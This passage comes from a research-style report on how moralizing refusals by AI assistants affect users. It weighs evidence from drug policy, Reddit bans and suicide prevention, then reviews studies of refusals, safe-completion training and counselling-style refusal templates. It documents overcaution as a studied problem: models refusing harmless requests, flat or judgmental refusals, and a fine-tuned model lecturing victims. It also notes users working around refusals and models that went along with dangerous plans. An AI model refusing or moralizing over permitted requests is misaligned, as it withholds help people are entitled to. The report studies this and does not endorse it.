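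The two percentages have different starting points, so we can't use them to calculate what share of the people who left the first site went to the second, or to conclude that nearly all of them did. Brown and colleagues found much less movement when they tracked browsing directly. Sites that ignore age laws may also be laxer about what they host, but neither study measured whether anyone came to harm.

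### Painkillers and heroin

OxyContin is a long-acting form of the opioid oxycodone. The original pill released a large dose over 12 hours, but people could crush it to snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping that pill to pharmacies and replaced it with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve.

For *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States* (2015), Cicero and Ellis surveyed 10,784 people entering treatment for opioid problems. The share who had misused OxyContin in the past month fell from 45% in early 2009 to 26% in late 2012, then levelled off. In 2014 they also asked 153 people who had misused the old pill what they did when the abuse-deterrent version replaced it. A third (51) kept using OxyContin, another 51 switched to other drugs, and only 5 stopped using drugs to get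 high. The other 46 had not used the old pill enough for the change to matter.

Of the 56 people who gave up OxyContin, 91% switched to another drug. Among the 37 whose replacement the researchers could classify, 26 named heroin. The true share who switched was probably lower, because the sample included only people who had entered treatment for an opioid problem, so it missed anyone who gave up drugs in 2010 and stayed off them.

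Of the 26 people who chose heroin, 17 said it was cheaper or easier to find than other opioids, and 10 wanted a stronger high. One person described the choice as "what will keep me from withdrawal right now".

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before 2010, heroin deaths had similar levels and trends in both groups. Afterwards they rose most where misuse had been common, by 3.1 per 100,000 people for each percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse. The additional heroin deaths roughly offset the prescription opioid deaths that the change prevented, so total overdose deaths did not change.

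Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached the same conclusion, partly because heroin deaths began climbing the month after the old pill was withdrawn. NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020) summarizes research by Powell and Pacula, who followed deaths until 2017 and found that total overdose deaths rose more in states with more initial misuse. From about 2013, the increase included deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids. Powell and Pacula infer that the new pill had helped illegal drug markets expand. The source people turn to can therefore become much worse after they switch to it.

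Other researchers doubt that heroin was the main substitute. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) estimated that in metropolitan areas where OxyContin misuse had been high, generic oxycodone made up for 55% or 68% of the lost OxyContin sales, depending on the method. It found that the reformulation had no significant effect on opioid deaths and rejected the idea that the new pill was the sole cause of the heroin epidemic, though it could not rule out that some users had switched to heroin. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the causal evidence as limited and mixed, in part because some research finds that the switch to heroin began before 2010.

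Some people switched to another prescription opioid first. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that increased use of Opana ER, a similar pill that people could still crush, offset about 41% of the fall in OxyContin use. The increase nearly matched the fall in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but offset only about 3% of it in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii. After Opana's maker changed its pill too, in 2012, more people moved to heroin in states where Opana use had been high. The differences between states suggest that substitution measured in one place can be a poor guide to substitution elsewhere.

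These researchers disagree about where people went, but no study that estimated the new pill's net effect on deaths found a reduction. The OxyContin case is therefore the best evidence that closing a source can fail to protect people even when it sharply reduces use of that source. It is also an extreme case, because people who depend on opioids become ill without them, whereas someone whose question goes unanswered can often wait.

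### Banned forums

In 2015, Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, banned several of them, including one for ridiculing fat people and a racist one. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) compared people who had posted in those two forums with similar Reddit users who had not. More of the forums' users than expected left Reddit, and those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. Many moved to other forums on Reddit, but hate speech did not increase there.

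The researchers measured hate speech with lists of words typical of the banned forums. Some of the drop could therefore reflect people no longer using a forum's slang after the forum closed, although the researchers removed terms that weren't mainly hateful. They could not follow the people who left Reddit and acknowledge that the ban may have moved the behaviour to other sites.

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that left Reddit. Members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved to their own website after Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. The other community was r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, which Reddit banned in 2017. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after.

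Their counts put rough limits on the share of posters who moved. Of about 80,000 people who had posted on r/The_Donald, 8,651 (11%) appeared on the new website under the same username. Others will have changed their usernames, but only 38,510 people posted on the new site, so the share can't have been much above 48%. For r/Incels, the same calculation gives between 2% and 13%. These limits leave out people who only read the forums or who went somewhere else.

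Daily posts on the Trump forum fell by 55% at the time of the move. Among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats, the proportion that software rated as toxic rose by 42%. Together, these changes suggest that the number of toxic posts about those targets fell by roughly a third, and probably by more, because members also mentioned the targets less often. The incel forum also shrank, but its toxicity did not change significantly.

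The average user of the new Trump site posted more than the average member had on Reddit, apparently because the most enthusiastic members were the most likely to move. People who appeared on both sites had been unusually active on Reddit, and on average they posted about 40% less after moving. An average across everyone who leaves can hide a small, committed group that ends up somewhere worse.

Reddit closed thousands more forums in June 2020 without banning the people who used them. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, analysed nearly all the comments left on the site and concluded that closing toxic forums can reduce hate speech without lowering user engagement. Users who lost a forum could still use the rest of the site. An assistant that declines one request but helps with a related one might keep its users for the same reason, though closing a forum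 is only loosely comparable to declining a request.

Reddit's bans were meant to protect other people from the users, while the claim about moralizing refusals is mainly about harm to the users themselves.

### Closures that save lives

The strongest evidence that people don't always go elsewhere comes from suicide prevention. Governments and local authorities have put barriers on bridges, banned the most dangerous pesticides and removed the poisonous component from household gas. These measures saved lives because some people did not switch to an equally lethal method.

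*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) summarizes 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies. The table gives its main results for three kinds of restriction.

| Restriction | Deaths at the site or by the method | Deaths elsewhere or by other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers at bridges and cliffs | Down 86% in one review | Up 44% at nearby sites in that review; no clear rise in another |
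| Bans on dangerous pesticides | Down 28–61% in the better studies | Mostly no rise, with exceptions in India and Taiwan |
| Safer household gas | Down in all 13 countries with usable figures | Up in 8 countries, down in 2, unchanged in 3 |

The 86% and the 44% are percentages of different numbers of deaths, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net effect. The best test is whether suicide fell overall, and after pesticide bans it did, by 7% to 45% in the better studies. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* reports that hanging became more common after the country restricted pesticides, but the rise was small compared with the fall in self-poisoning, and the overall suicide rate dropped markedly.

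The evidence from household gas is weaker because other suicide methods often became more common. Restrictions on guns show only small effects. Steeg and colleagues also rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, often because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or explained why they left studies out. Few of these measures can be tested in a randomized trial, and suicide rates also change for other reasons. Even so, the results on pesticides come from several countries, and some of the studies accounted for existing trends.

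According to *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, substitution is often incomplete because suicidal crises are usually short and people tend to prefer a particular method. A barrier may delay an attempt until the crisis has passed. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* adds that people who switch may use something less lethal. In the formula, both *d* and *h*₂ are low here, whereas both were high for many OxyContin users.

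An assistant that refuses to describe a suicide method may work like a bridge barrier, by making a dangerous act harder during a short crisis. This is a good reason for some refusals, but nothing in the research suggests that the delay works better with a reproach.

The comparison fails for the person with the lorazepam because a pesticide ban removes the poison, while an assistant that won't discuss the tablet leaves the person still holding it. The formula is based on the assumption that people who don't go elsewhere escape the risk. That is roughly true of someone who stops using a drug, but not of someone who only stops asking about it. A low diversion share after a refusal could therefore mean that many people are guessing the answer.

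### Services without conditions

Insite, a supervised injection site that opened in Vancouver in 2003, provides a different test because it expanded access. People bring their own drugs and inject them with medical staff nearby. Critics argued that if people need pressure before they will deal with a drug problem, a service that lets them carry on should delay treatment.

*Rate of detoxification service use and its impact* (2007) linked the records of 1,031 users of the injection site to those of residential detoxification centres. Their odds of using detoxification were 1.32 times as high in the year after the site opened as in the year before (95% interval 1.11 to 1.58). If 10 in every 100 had used it in the year before, about 13 would have in the year after. Those who went through detoxification were also more likely to start methadone or another addiction treatment, and they visited the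 injection site less often in the month after discharge.

The researchers used records rather than self-reports, but the study had no comparison group. People may start using an injection site when their drug problem is getting worse, which is also when they are most likely to need detoxification. Those who chose detoxification may also have already been more ready for further treatment. The study is better evidence against the critics' fear than for the claim that the site caused people to seek treatment.

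Other figures from Insite sound more impressive but are harder to interpret. The Ontario HIV Treatment Network (OHTN) cites a study in which 23% of the site's clients had stopped injecting by the end and another 57% had entered addiction treatment. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have done so without Insite. *Injection drug use cessation* (2011) followed 1,090 people and found that those on methadone were more likely to stop injecting for at least six months. It recruited all of them at Insite, so it also lacks a comparison group of people who didn't use the site.

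The site probably reduced deaths as well. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, a review of reviews, reports that lethal overdoses within 500 metres of a supervised site fell by 35%. It also reports no overdose deaths inside the Vancouver site or a similar one in Sydney. However, it rates the certainty of the evidence on supervised sites as low or very low.

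Syringe programmes give clean needles to people who inject drugs and offer them contact without requiring them to stop. *Three decades of research in substance use disorder treatment* (Jakubowski, Fowler and Fox, 2023), a scoping review of 51 papers on these programmes as a way into treatment, reports that many refer people to treatment and some provide it on site. Scoping reviews map the research on a subject and don't usually combine the results into one estimate, so this one can't settle how many people enter treatment because of such a programme. *Is your syringe services program cost-saving to society?* states that any link to treatment must be voluntary. That is a principle of good practice, and testing it would require comparing programmes that press people to enter treatment with programmes that don't.

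Supervised consumption sites such as Vancouver's Insite are the most relevant to moralizing, because they accept people who are still using drugs. But they also offer clean equipment, medical help and a route into treatment, which an AI assistant can't provide. Insite's users see its staff as helpful, trustworthy and respectful, according to the Government of Canada, and the site also encourages them to seek counselling and treatment. Respect may be part of why people accept that encouragement, but nobody can tell how much it contributes, because Vancouver had no similar site with less respectful staff for comparison.

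### Looking elsewhere for drug information

If an assistant won't answer someone's question about drugs, what happens to them depends on where they look next. A web search about lorazepam and alcohol could bring up the CDC's warning against combining them. That is far better than a bare refusal and may be as useful as anything the assistant could safely have said.

Peer forums are harder to judge. After the OxyContin change, some people used the internet to learn how to get around the new pill's tamper resistance. One person Cicero and Ellis interviewed had researched how other users did it and said "it was time consuming, but it worked". *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions* tracked message boards about recreational drugs before and after the change. The researchers counted the new tampering recipes and, separately, those that seemed feasible. Discussion of OxyContin rose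 before the new pill arrived, then fell below its earlier level.

A feasible recipe can be accurate and still make drug use more dangerous, so a reliable forum isn't necessarily safe. Experienced users on the same forum might also give good advice, without disapproval, about which drugs not to mix. The researchers studied tampering and enthusiasm for particular drugs, so their results don't show how often such advice is right. The sedative user might get a sound warning from one member and "I do it all the time" from another, and a frightened newcomer may not know which reply to trust.

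A drug-checking service can analyse a sample of a drug and tell the owner what it contains, which no assistant can do. For someone who bought "lorazepam" from a dealer, the main danger may be that the tablet is something else, and even a full and friendly answer about lorazepam would not address that. Sending this person to a drug-checking service would help, even if the assistant refused to discuss a dose. The service would be much less useful to someone whose tablet came from a pharmacy and whose problem is the four drinks.

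Opening hours also affect where people go. Most people who moved from OxyContin to heroin chose what was cheap and easy to get, and people looking for information may do the same. Late at night, pharmacies and drug-checking services may be closed, but search engines, forums and other AI assistants are still available.

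## How do people react when an AI assistant refuses or judges them?

People dislike refusals from AI assistants, and some feel ashamed, insulted or abandoned. It is much less clear how much of this is due to moral judgment, because most studies compare refusals that differ in content as well as tone.

### Does a machine's judgment count?

A moralizing refusal can shame people only if they care what a machine appears to think of them, and there is good evidence that they worry about this less than they would with a human. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a 2014 experiment, reported in *It's Only a Computer*, in which an animated character on a screen interviewed them about their health. They told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled the character, and the others that a researcher in another room controlled it and could see and hear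 them. They separately varied who actually controlled the character, which let them isolate the effect of what participants believed.

Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether a human or a computer was actually in control affected neither measure. The same team published a journal paper, led by Gale Lucas, in which people disclosed more when they thought they were speaking only to a computer. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* quotes the researchers' explanation that people had a sense that "no one is observing or judging". According to USC Today, participants who thought they were talking to a computer were more honest about their symptoms, even embarrassing ones.

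Gratch and colleagues excluded more than 50 people who, when asked after the experiment, gave the wrong answer about who had controlled the character. Without those people, the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how trusting they were. The character was also designed to be supportive and never refused or criticized anyone, so the results show that people expect less judgment from a machine, but not how they react if it judges them.

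More recent studies of language models fit the same pattern, though they rely on users' self-reports. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) describes people with mental health disorders who use these models. One had deliberately kept things from a therapist but felt freer to tell ChatGPT. Another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with a model than with a counsellor or GP. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of software for changing health habits, participants wrote about painful subjects such as the death of a relative. They said they shared more than they normally would with other people, mainly because the system seemed non-judgmental.

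Other research is less favourable to machines. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites controlled comparisons in which people chose much the same topics with a human, a humanoid robot and a voice-only agent, though they may have gone into more depth with some than with others. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) concludes from a mixed set of studies that people often hold back with conversational software in general because they feel judged by it. In one of those studies, people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to an "AI assistant". Perhaps people care more about a machine's judgment when it seems more like a person.

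This leads to two opposite predictions about moralizing. If people open up to a machine because its opinion has no consequences, they should be able to dismiss its disapproval. But people who chose an assistant to avoid judgment may be hurt more when it judges them. One user told Tang and colleagues how he had felt when ChatGPT wouldn't discuss something: "You're my friend, you're supposed to talk to me about everything." Both predictions could be right for different people, depending on whether they treat the assistant as a tool or as a companion.

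The 2014 experiment also suggests how refusals could do harm without hurting anyone's feelings. People opened up because they believed nobody was watching. A refusal can remind users that a company wrote the rules and may be keeping a record. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees described flat refusals as "corporate", and another said that pushback made him worry about his privacy. If this reaction is common, even a polite refusal could make people disclose less.

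### Reactance to a chatbot

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) is the closest test of whether people resist a chatbot's criticism. In the study, 158 Americans imagined that they were about to ignore good advice. In one scenario, they had high blood pressure and wanted a large fast-food meal. In another, they had resolved to cut their emissions but wanted to fly to see a relative. Participants told a chatbot about the plan, and the chatbot tried to talk them out of it in one of three styles. Each person did this twice, with different scenarios but the same style.

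One style was a plain command and another was polite. In the third, the chatbot appeared to reveal a low opinion of the plan by accident before correcting itself. Participants rated their reactions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A researcher classified their stated intentions without knowing which style they had seen.

| Style | Example | Felt angry | Felt freedom was threatened | Found it persuasive | Intention unaffected | Would change plan |
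|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "You should not buy a new larger television." | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 | 52% | 11% |
| Polite | "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal…" | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 27% | 33% |
| Slip | "…something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle." | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 40% | 22% |

Commands did worst, and a few people described the boomerang effect that researchers have found with health messages. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct", and added, "I don't want a technological parent." People can evidently feel reactance even when they know the critic is a machine. But reactions were mild on average, and even people who got commands tended to disagree that the message had made them angry.

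The slips are the most relevant to moralizing because they imply disapproval. They made people feel about as angry as the commands did, and guiltier than the polite messages did (2.53 versus 2.10). One participant "felt offended and kinda upset like I was being shamed", and would probably not have eaten afterwards. Another, who had imagined not voting, felt guilty and reconsidered. Others found the chatbot funny, like a sarcastic friend. Overall, the slips persuaded people more than the commands did, so implied disapproval doesn't seem to be worse than an order, at least when it comes with a suggestion and some humour.

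Politeness also had drawbacks. Many participants found the polite chatbot bland, and one expected to forget what it had said. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment in which people exercised harder for an impolite robot than for a polite one. If a user needs to act on a warning immediately, a plain "don't take it" might help more than an invitation to consider alternatives.

The experiment probably understates how much a real rebuke can hurt, because people imagining that they want a pizza have little to be ashamed of. It may also overstate the benefit of politeness, because the polite messages often gave a reason while the commands did not. People's answers about an imagined situation are a rough guide to how they would act in a real one. The chatbot only gave advice, so the experiment can't show how people react when judgment comes with a refusal.

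### Different ways to refuse

Studies of refusals have mostly varied the reason an assistant gives and what else it offers. In an early example, *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of refusal: declining without a reason, giving a factual reason, giving an opinion, and diverting the user to something else. One of their two studies covered requests beyond the model's abilities, and the other covered requests restricted by its developer's policies.

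Participants generally liked being diverted. They found the brief denial with no reason more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than the other styles, including the opinionated one, which is the closest to moralizing. Removing the moral comment from a refusal without replacing it may therefore leave users just as unhappy. The study tested refusals from the time of GPT-4, and newer assistants decline requests rather differently.

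Zheng and colleagues ran a larger study. Their 480 participants each rated eight replies, 3,840 in all. Every participant played both innocent and malicious users. For instance, they might ask for classic jokes either to fill a light-hearted coffee-table book or to rework them so as to offend a particular group. The wording of the request was the same in both cases. The reply could be one of five types:

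- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- a refusal that redirected the user to a related, safer subject;
- partial compliance;
- full compliance.

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study liked full compliance best, followed by partial compliance. Refusals with a reason came next, slightly ahead of redirection, and flat refusals came last. Ratings depended mainly on whether the reply matched what participants expected, and hardly at all on whether they were playing someone with a good or a bad motive. This fits the idea that judgment from an assistant hurts more when the user expected acceptance, although the study did not test that directly.

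Participants preferred full compliance even when playing malicious users, and they reacted worse to refusals in that role than when playing innocent users. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a refusal was right. Some of the anger at refusals comes from people who wanted something they shouldn't have, and a developer would have to help them to eliminate that anger. However, the participants were only acting, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in character.

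Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply in which the assistant seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and never says that it is withholding anything. Users may like it partly because they don't realize that the assistant has refused. This matters little if they wanted a joke, but the person with the lorazepam might take a general remark about alcohol and sedatives for the whole answer and not think to ask a pharmacist.

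Zheng and colleagues also looked at why assistants seldom respond with partial compliance. They tested five reward models, which score replies during training to teach the assistant which kinds to produce, and used GPT-4o as a sixth judge. Partial compliance often scored lowest of all the kinds of refusal. When the user had a malicious motive, several of the reward models scored flat refusals highest. Training on such scores would push assistants away from the refusals users mind least. The researchers did not score moralizing separately, so their results can't show whether training encourages it.

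None of these studies isolates a moralizing tone. The design of *Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and Zhu, 2026) comes closest. In that study, a chatbot refused ordinary requests from 22 creative writers, such as a request to write the start of a story. It used five tones, one of them "criticizing", and could combine any of them with the same kinds of explanation and alternatives.

Writers' reactions depended on their stage of writing, their beliefs about good writing, and the role they wanted the AI to play. This suggests that the same tone can suit one user and put off another. But the study was qualitative, so it didn't measure how much harm a critical tone does on average. The setting also matters, because a writer who asks for help with a plot has much less reason to feel ashamed than someone who asks about mixing alcohol and pills.

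### What users vote for

Ratings in an experiment may not match what people choose when they ask their own questions. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to sort replies by whether they refused the request or only attached a caveat, and by whether the reason was ethical or technical.

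The last column of the table shows how each type of reply changed the chance of winning compared with an ordinary answer. It adjusts for which models were competing, the other model's type of reply, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the prompt.

| Type of reply | Example | Comparisons won | Adjusted difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | Names the capital of France | 36% | – |
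| Answer with an ethical caveat | Doesn't encourage gambling, but gives a betting formula | 38% | −7 |
| Answer with a technical caveat | Can't be sure of a team's line-up, but suggests one | 30% | −10 |
| Technical refusal | Has no live data on the price of gold | 16% | −21 |
| Ethical refusal | Won't explain how to hack a computer | 8% | −37 |

Ethical refusals did far worse than technical ones. Pasch suggests that users may find them patronizing, which would support the case against moralizing, but the categories are based on the reason for a refusal, not its tone. Pasch's own example of an ethical refusal, "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", contains no moral judgment.

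Technical refusals may also do better because they are more often the right reply. A model without live data can't provide today's gold price, so if the other model quotes one, it is probably made up. After an ethical refusal, the voter can often see from the other reply that an answer was possible. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time.

When a model gave users what they wanted, an ethical caveat lost it no more votes than a technical one. This suggests that most of the penalty for an ethical refusal comes from the lack of help rather than the moral language. The comparison is imperfect because ethical caveats were rare (1,235 replies), and a line about not encouraging gambling is milder than calling someone irresponsible.

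Voters were somewhat more forgiving when a refusal seemed justified. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when moderation software flagged the prompt as harmful and 7% when it did not. About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts the software did not flag, such as requests for light-hearted jokes or help cheating in a video game. Someone with a prescription who asks about a safe dose presumably also thinks the question is legitimate, and would resent a refusal more than someone who knew their request was forbidden.

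An increase of one standard deviation in the length of an ethical refusal raised its chance of winning by 9 percentage points. The extra length could come from a lecture, an explanation or a useful alternative, and Pasch did not separate them. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that voters object to every extra sentence in a refusal.

Chatbot Arena results are good evidence that people dislike refusals, but they can't show whether anyone felt judged or became less willing to seek help. Visitors come to compare models, and when one model refuses, they usually have another reply in front of them. Their votes also don't show why they preferred a reply.

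### Refusals during mental health support

In August 2025, Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 Americans who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Thirteen of the users had received a refusal while seeking support. Both groups read example refusals based on news stories and Reddit posts, and rated the psychological impact of each on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful.

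The professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and the users 3.64, both close to the neutral point of 4. With so few people and such varied answers, the difference of 0.43 could easily be due to chance. Together, the two groups expected better effects in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49). The examples probably made refusals look worse than they usually are, because people post about bad experiences more than good ones. This makes the near-neutral ratings fairly reassuring, although the raters were judging what had happened to someone else.

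The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The user who felt shame, a woman who relied on ChatGPT partly because of a disability, said of her first refusal that "this feels awful". She later preferred blunt refusals because she could at least tell what was happening. She found the gentler kind, in which stock phrases appear inside a friendly reply, "camouflaged" and distancing. Her preference is the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found, perhaps because she had used assistants long enough to notice evasive replies.

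She also described a refusal that she minded less. Replika, a companion app, apologized and said it was still learning how to talk about the topic, which put the blame on the app. This is one person's recollection, not a controlled comparison, but it is some of the most direct evidence that blame matters separately from the refusal itself.

Other users took offence at replies that contained no moral judgment. The man who mentioned that alcohol now made him tired felt "infantilized" when the assistant told him to speak to a doctor, because he already knew he could. A woman who wanted to discuss a prayer was insulted when the assistant said it couldn't break curses. Both felt the assistant had misunderstood them and treated them as a risk.

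The woman who asked about the prayer switched to Gemini. The man whom ChatGPT advised to seek help felt at first that he was "losing a friend". He later agreed with the advice and wished he had been able to listen sooner without getting angry. His account suggests that an emotional reaction can delay people from seeking help without preventing it, but a delay can be dangerous in a crisis. A third user also came to accept a refusal as a machine trying to be safe, yet "still felt like nobody could help me".

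Some users had reasons to ignore a referral however kindly the assistant worded it. The woman with a disability avoided 988, the American crisis line, because she feared that it would check her location or that the police would turn up. She also found stock suggestions such as taking a walk upsetting, because they ignored what she was able to do.

The professionals generally thought that assistants should refer people to human care, because nobody can predict how a user in crisis will interpret a model's reply. But one warned that a person who already felt hopeless would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me", and another thought that giving someone only a crisis number could feel like hanging up on them. She understood why one assistant had refused to say where to find methamphetamine, but said that a clinician would have asked what the person hoped to get from the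 drug.

These accounts make the emotional steps of the claim believable, since people do feel shame and anger after refusals and some of them leave. But everyone in the study volunteered, and people with strong feelings about refusals may have been more likely to do so. The interviews also can't separate the effect of moral judgment from the effects of losing support, being misunderstood or getting useless advice.

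### Trying again and going elsewhere

Many people respond to a refusal by trying to get round it. Kireyev's chat logs showed people doing this, but not why. Grosse and Ebert (2025) asked people for their reasons in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a summer 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used AI assistants at least weekly. An assistant had refused a request from 351 of them, and about two-thirds as many (231) had tried to make an assistant produce something it had at first refused.

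Of the 231, 129 wanted to explore what the assistant could do, 121 did it for entertainment, and 120 wanted specific information. These were the three reasons offered, and many people gave more than one. One person added that the assistant had misinterpreted the request, saying "I was doing nothing wrong".

About half of those who pushed back wanted information, and these users matter most for the claim about worse sources. Grosse and Ebert did not ask what the information was, so it could have been anything from a medical dose to a quiz answer. They also did not ask about shame or the wording of the refusal. They suggest that "exploring a new technology" would usually be a better description of attempts to get round a refusal than "jailbreaking", which researchers often use for any such attempt.

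A user who pushes back stays with the same assistant, which may be safer than leaving if the assistant eventually gives a good warning. It is less safe if the user asks again without mentioning the four drinks. A survey about jailbreaking would probably not count that omission, because the user may feel they are just asking a simpler question.

Switching assistants is also easy. Among the British users, 93% used ChatGPT, 36% used Copilot and 21% used Gemini, so many had a second assistant to try. Models without safeguards are widely available too. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 published between January 2024 and March 2026. These figures show that users have alternatives, but not how many turn to them after a refusal or whether moralizing makes that more likely.

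None of these researchers followed people after a refusal to see whether they sought help or came to harm, and nobody else appears to have done so. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to use the assistant again, and Cox and colleagues asked participants what they would do in an imagined situation. The closest evidence on later help-seeking in these studies is the recollection of the man who wished he had listened to ChatGPT sooner.

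## Can an assistant refuse without moralizing, and what does that cost?

An assistant can refuse without passing judgment and usually give more help at the same time. The main danger is overcorrection. Models trained to sound warm make more factual errors, and families have sued OpenAI over deaths in which ChatGPT allegedly went along with dangerous plans.

### Rewarding the reply instead of the refusal

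Older safety training taught models to decide whether a request looked harmful, then either answer in full or decline. Yuan and colleagues show how brittle this approach was, using two requests for the same figures on igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, answered the more technical-sounding request in full and responded to the other with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

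OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe-completion training, which evaluates the reply instead of the request. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining courteously with a brief reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, OpenAI applies the reward described earlier, helpfulness multiplied by safety.

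Suppose two refusals are both fully safe, but a bare one scores 0.1 for helpfulness and one with good advice scores 0.7. A comply-or-refuse rule would count both as correct and reward them equally. The new rule would give them rewards of 0.1 and 0.7, so the training favours adding the advice. When asked the technical version of the firework question, GPT-5 withheld the figures but pointed to fire codes and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

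Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of safe-completion training by building two versions of a smaller model that differed only in training method. Human reviewers compared the two versions' replies to real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In a larger set of about 9,000 prompts, where a model graded the replies, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Safe-completion training produced unsafe replies slightly more often on malicious requests about illicit acts, though the researchers think these extra failures were mild.

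OpenAI was testing its own method, and the four kinds of content it analysed (illicit acts, erotica, hate and private information) don't include self-harm or medical advice. It also didn't measure tone. On its helpfulness scale, a hard refusal gets the lowest mark and general education about risks gets the next one up, so a lecture that contains a warning could score higher than a polite "no". Li and colleagues found that GPT-5's refusals are still often judgmental, so this training doesn't remove moralizing.

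### Refusals modelled on counselling

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, worked on the wording directly. They paired 8,019 risky prompts with refusals that draw on crisis support, motivational interviewing and similar methods. The prompts cover suicide and self-harm, substance use, weapons, violence and sexual crimes. Each reply has four parts:

1. a clear but supportive refusal;
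2. a short calming or self-help step;
3. a referral to outside help;
4. a brief supportive closing.

The replies are much less varied than the prompts, because the researchers based them on 14 handwritten examples.

They tried two ways of getting Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available model, to write like this. One was a long system prompt describing the method, and the other was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the pairs. Another AI model graded the replies to 500 new prompts. The last two rows of the table come from a separate test of whether a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar.

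| Measure | Ordinary prompt | PsychoSafe prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Referred the user to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Use of psychological methods (1–5) | 3.38 | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Relevance to the user's message (1–5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Overall quality (0–100) | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |
| Refused harmless requests that sound unsafe | 12.4% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
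| Refused genuinely unsafe requests | 63.0% | 78.5% | 15.0% |

The PsychoSafe prompt raised overall quality by 20 points, or 28.1%. About three-quarters of that gain came from referrals and psychological methods, which the prompt told the model to include, so the score partly measures whether the model followed instructions. The prompt also nearly doubled refusals of harmless requests. For users who resent any refusal, the extra refusals could outweigh any benefit from the kinder wording.

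Fine-tuning made the replies less relevant. The model often used a generic crisis script, even for factual questions, and assumed emotions or intentions that the user hadn't expressed. It sometimes treated victims or witnesses as perpetrators and invited them to reflect on their morals. A refusal can therefore follow a compassionate template and still moralize, which could be worse than a curt "no" for someone who has just been hurt.

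No distressed person took part in the study. Two people, one of them a doctoral student in psychology, rated 50 replies to check the AI grader, and their agreement with it was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.57 and 0.61). Barmina and colleagues say that their scores are not evidence of safety or clinical benefit. Their sample reply to a question about self-injury also gives some reason for caution, because it runs to nearly 300 words, puts the crisis line about halfway through, and never suggests moving anything sharp out of reach.

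### Rewriting a refusal

The person with the lorazepam might get this moralizing refusal: "I can't help with that. Mixing drink and pills is irresponsible, and you should ask yourself why you are doing it."

The first change is to cut the judgment of the person, which leaves "I can't help with that." The evidence for this comes from experiments in which therapy clients resisted more when the therapist confronted them, and from Kim and colleagues' finding that insults pushed readers away from a message. This is the only one of the changes that affects tone alone. It isn't enough, because it leaves a bare refusal, which participants in Wester and colleagues' study liked less than a refusal that included an opinion.

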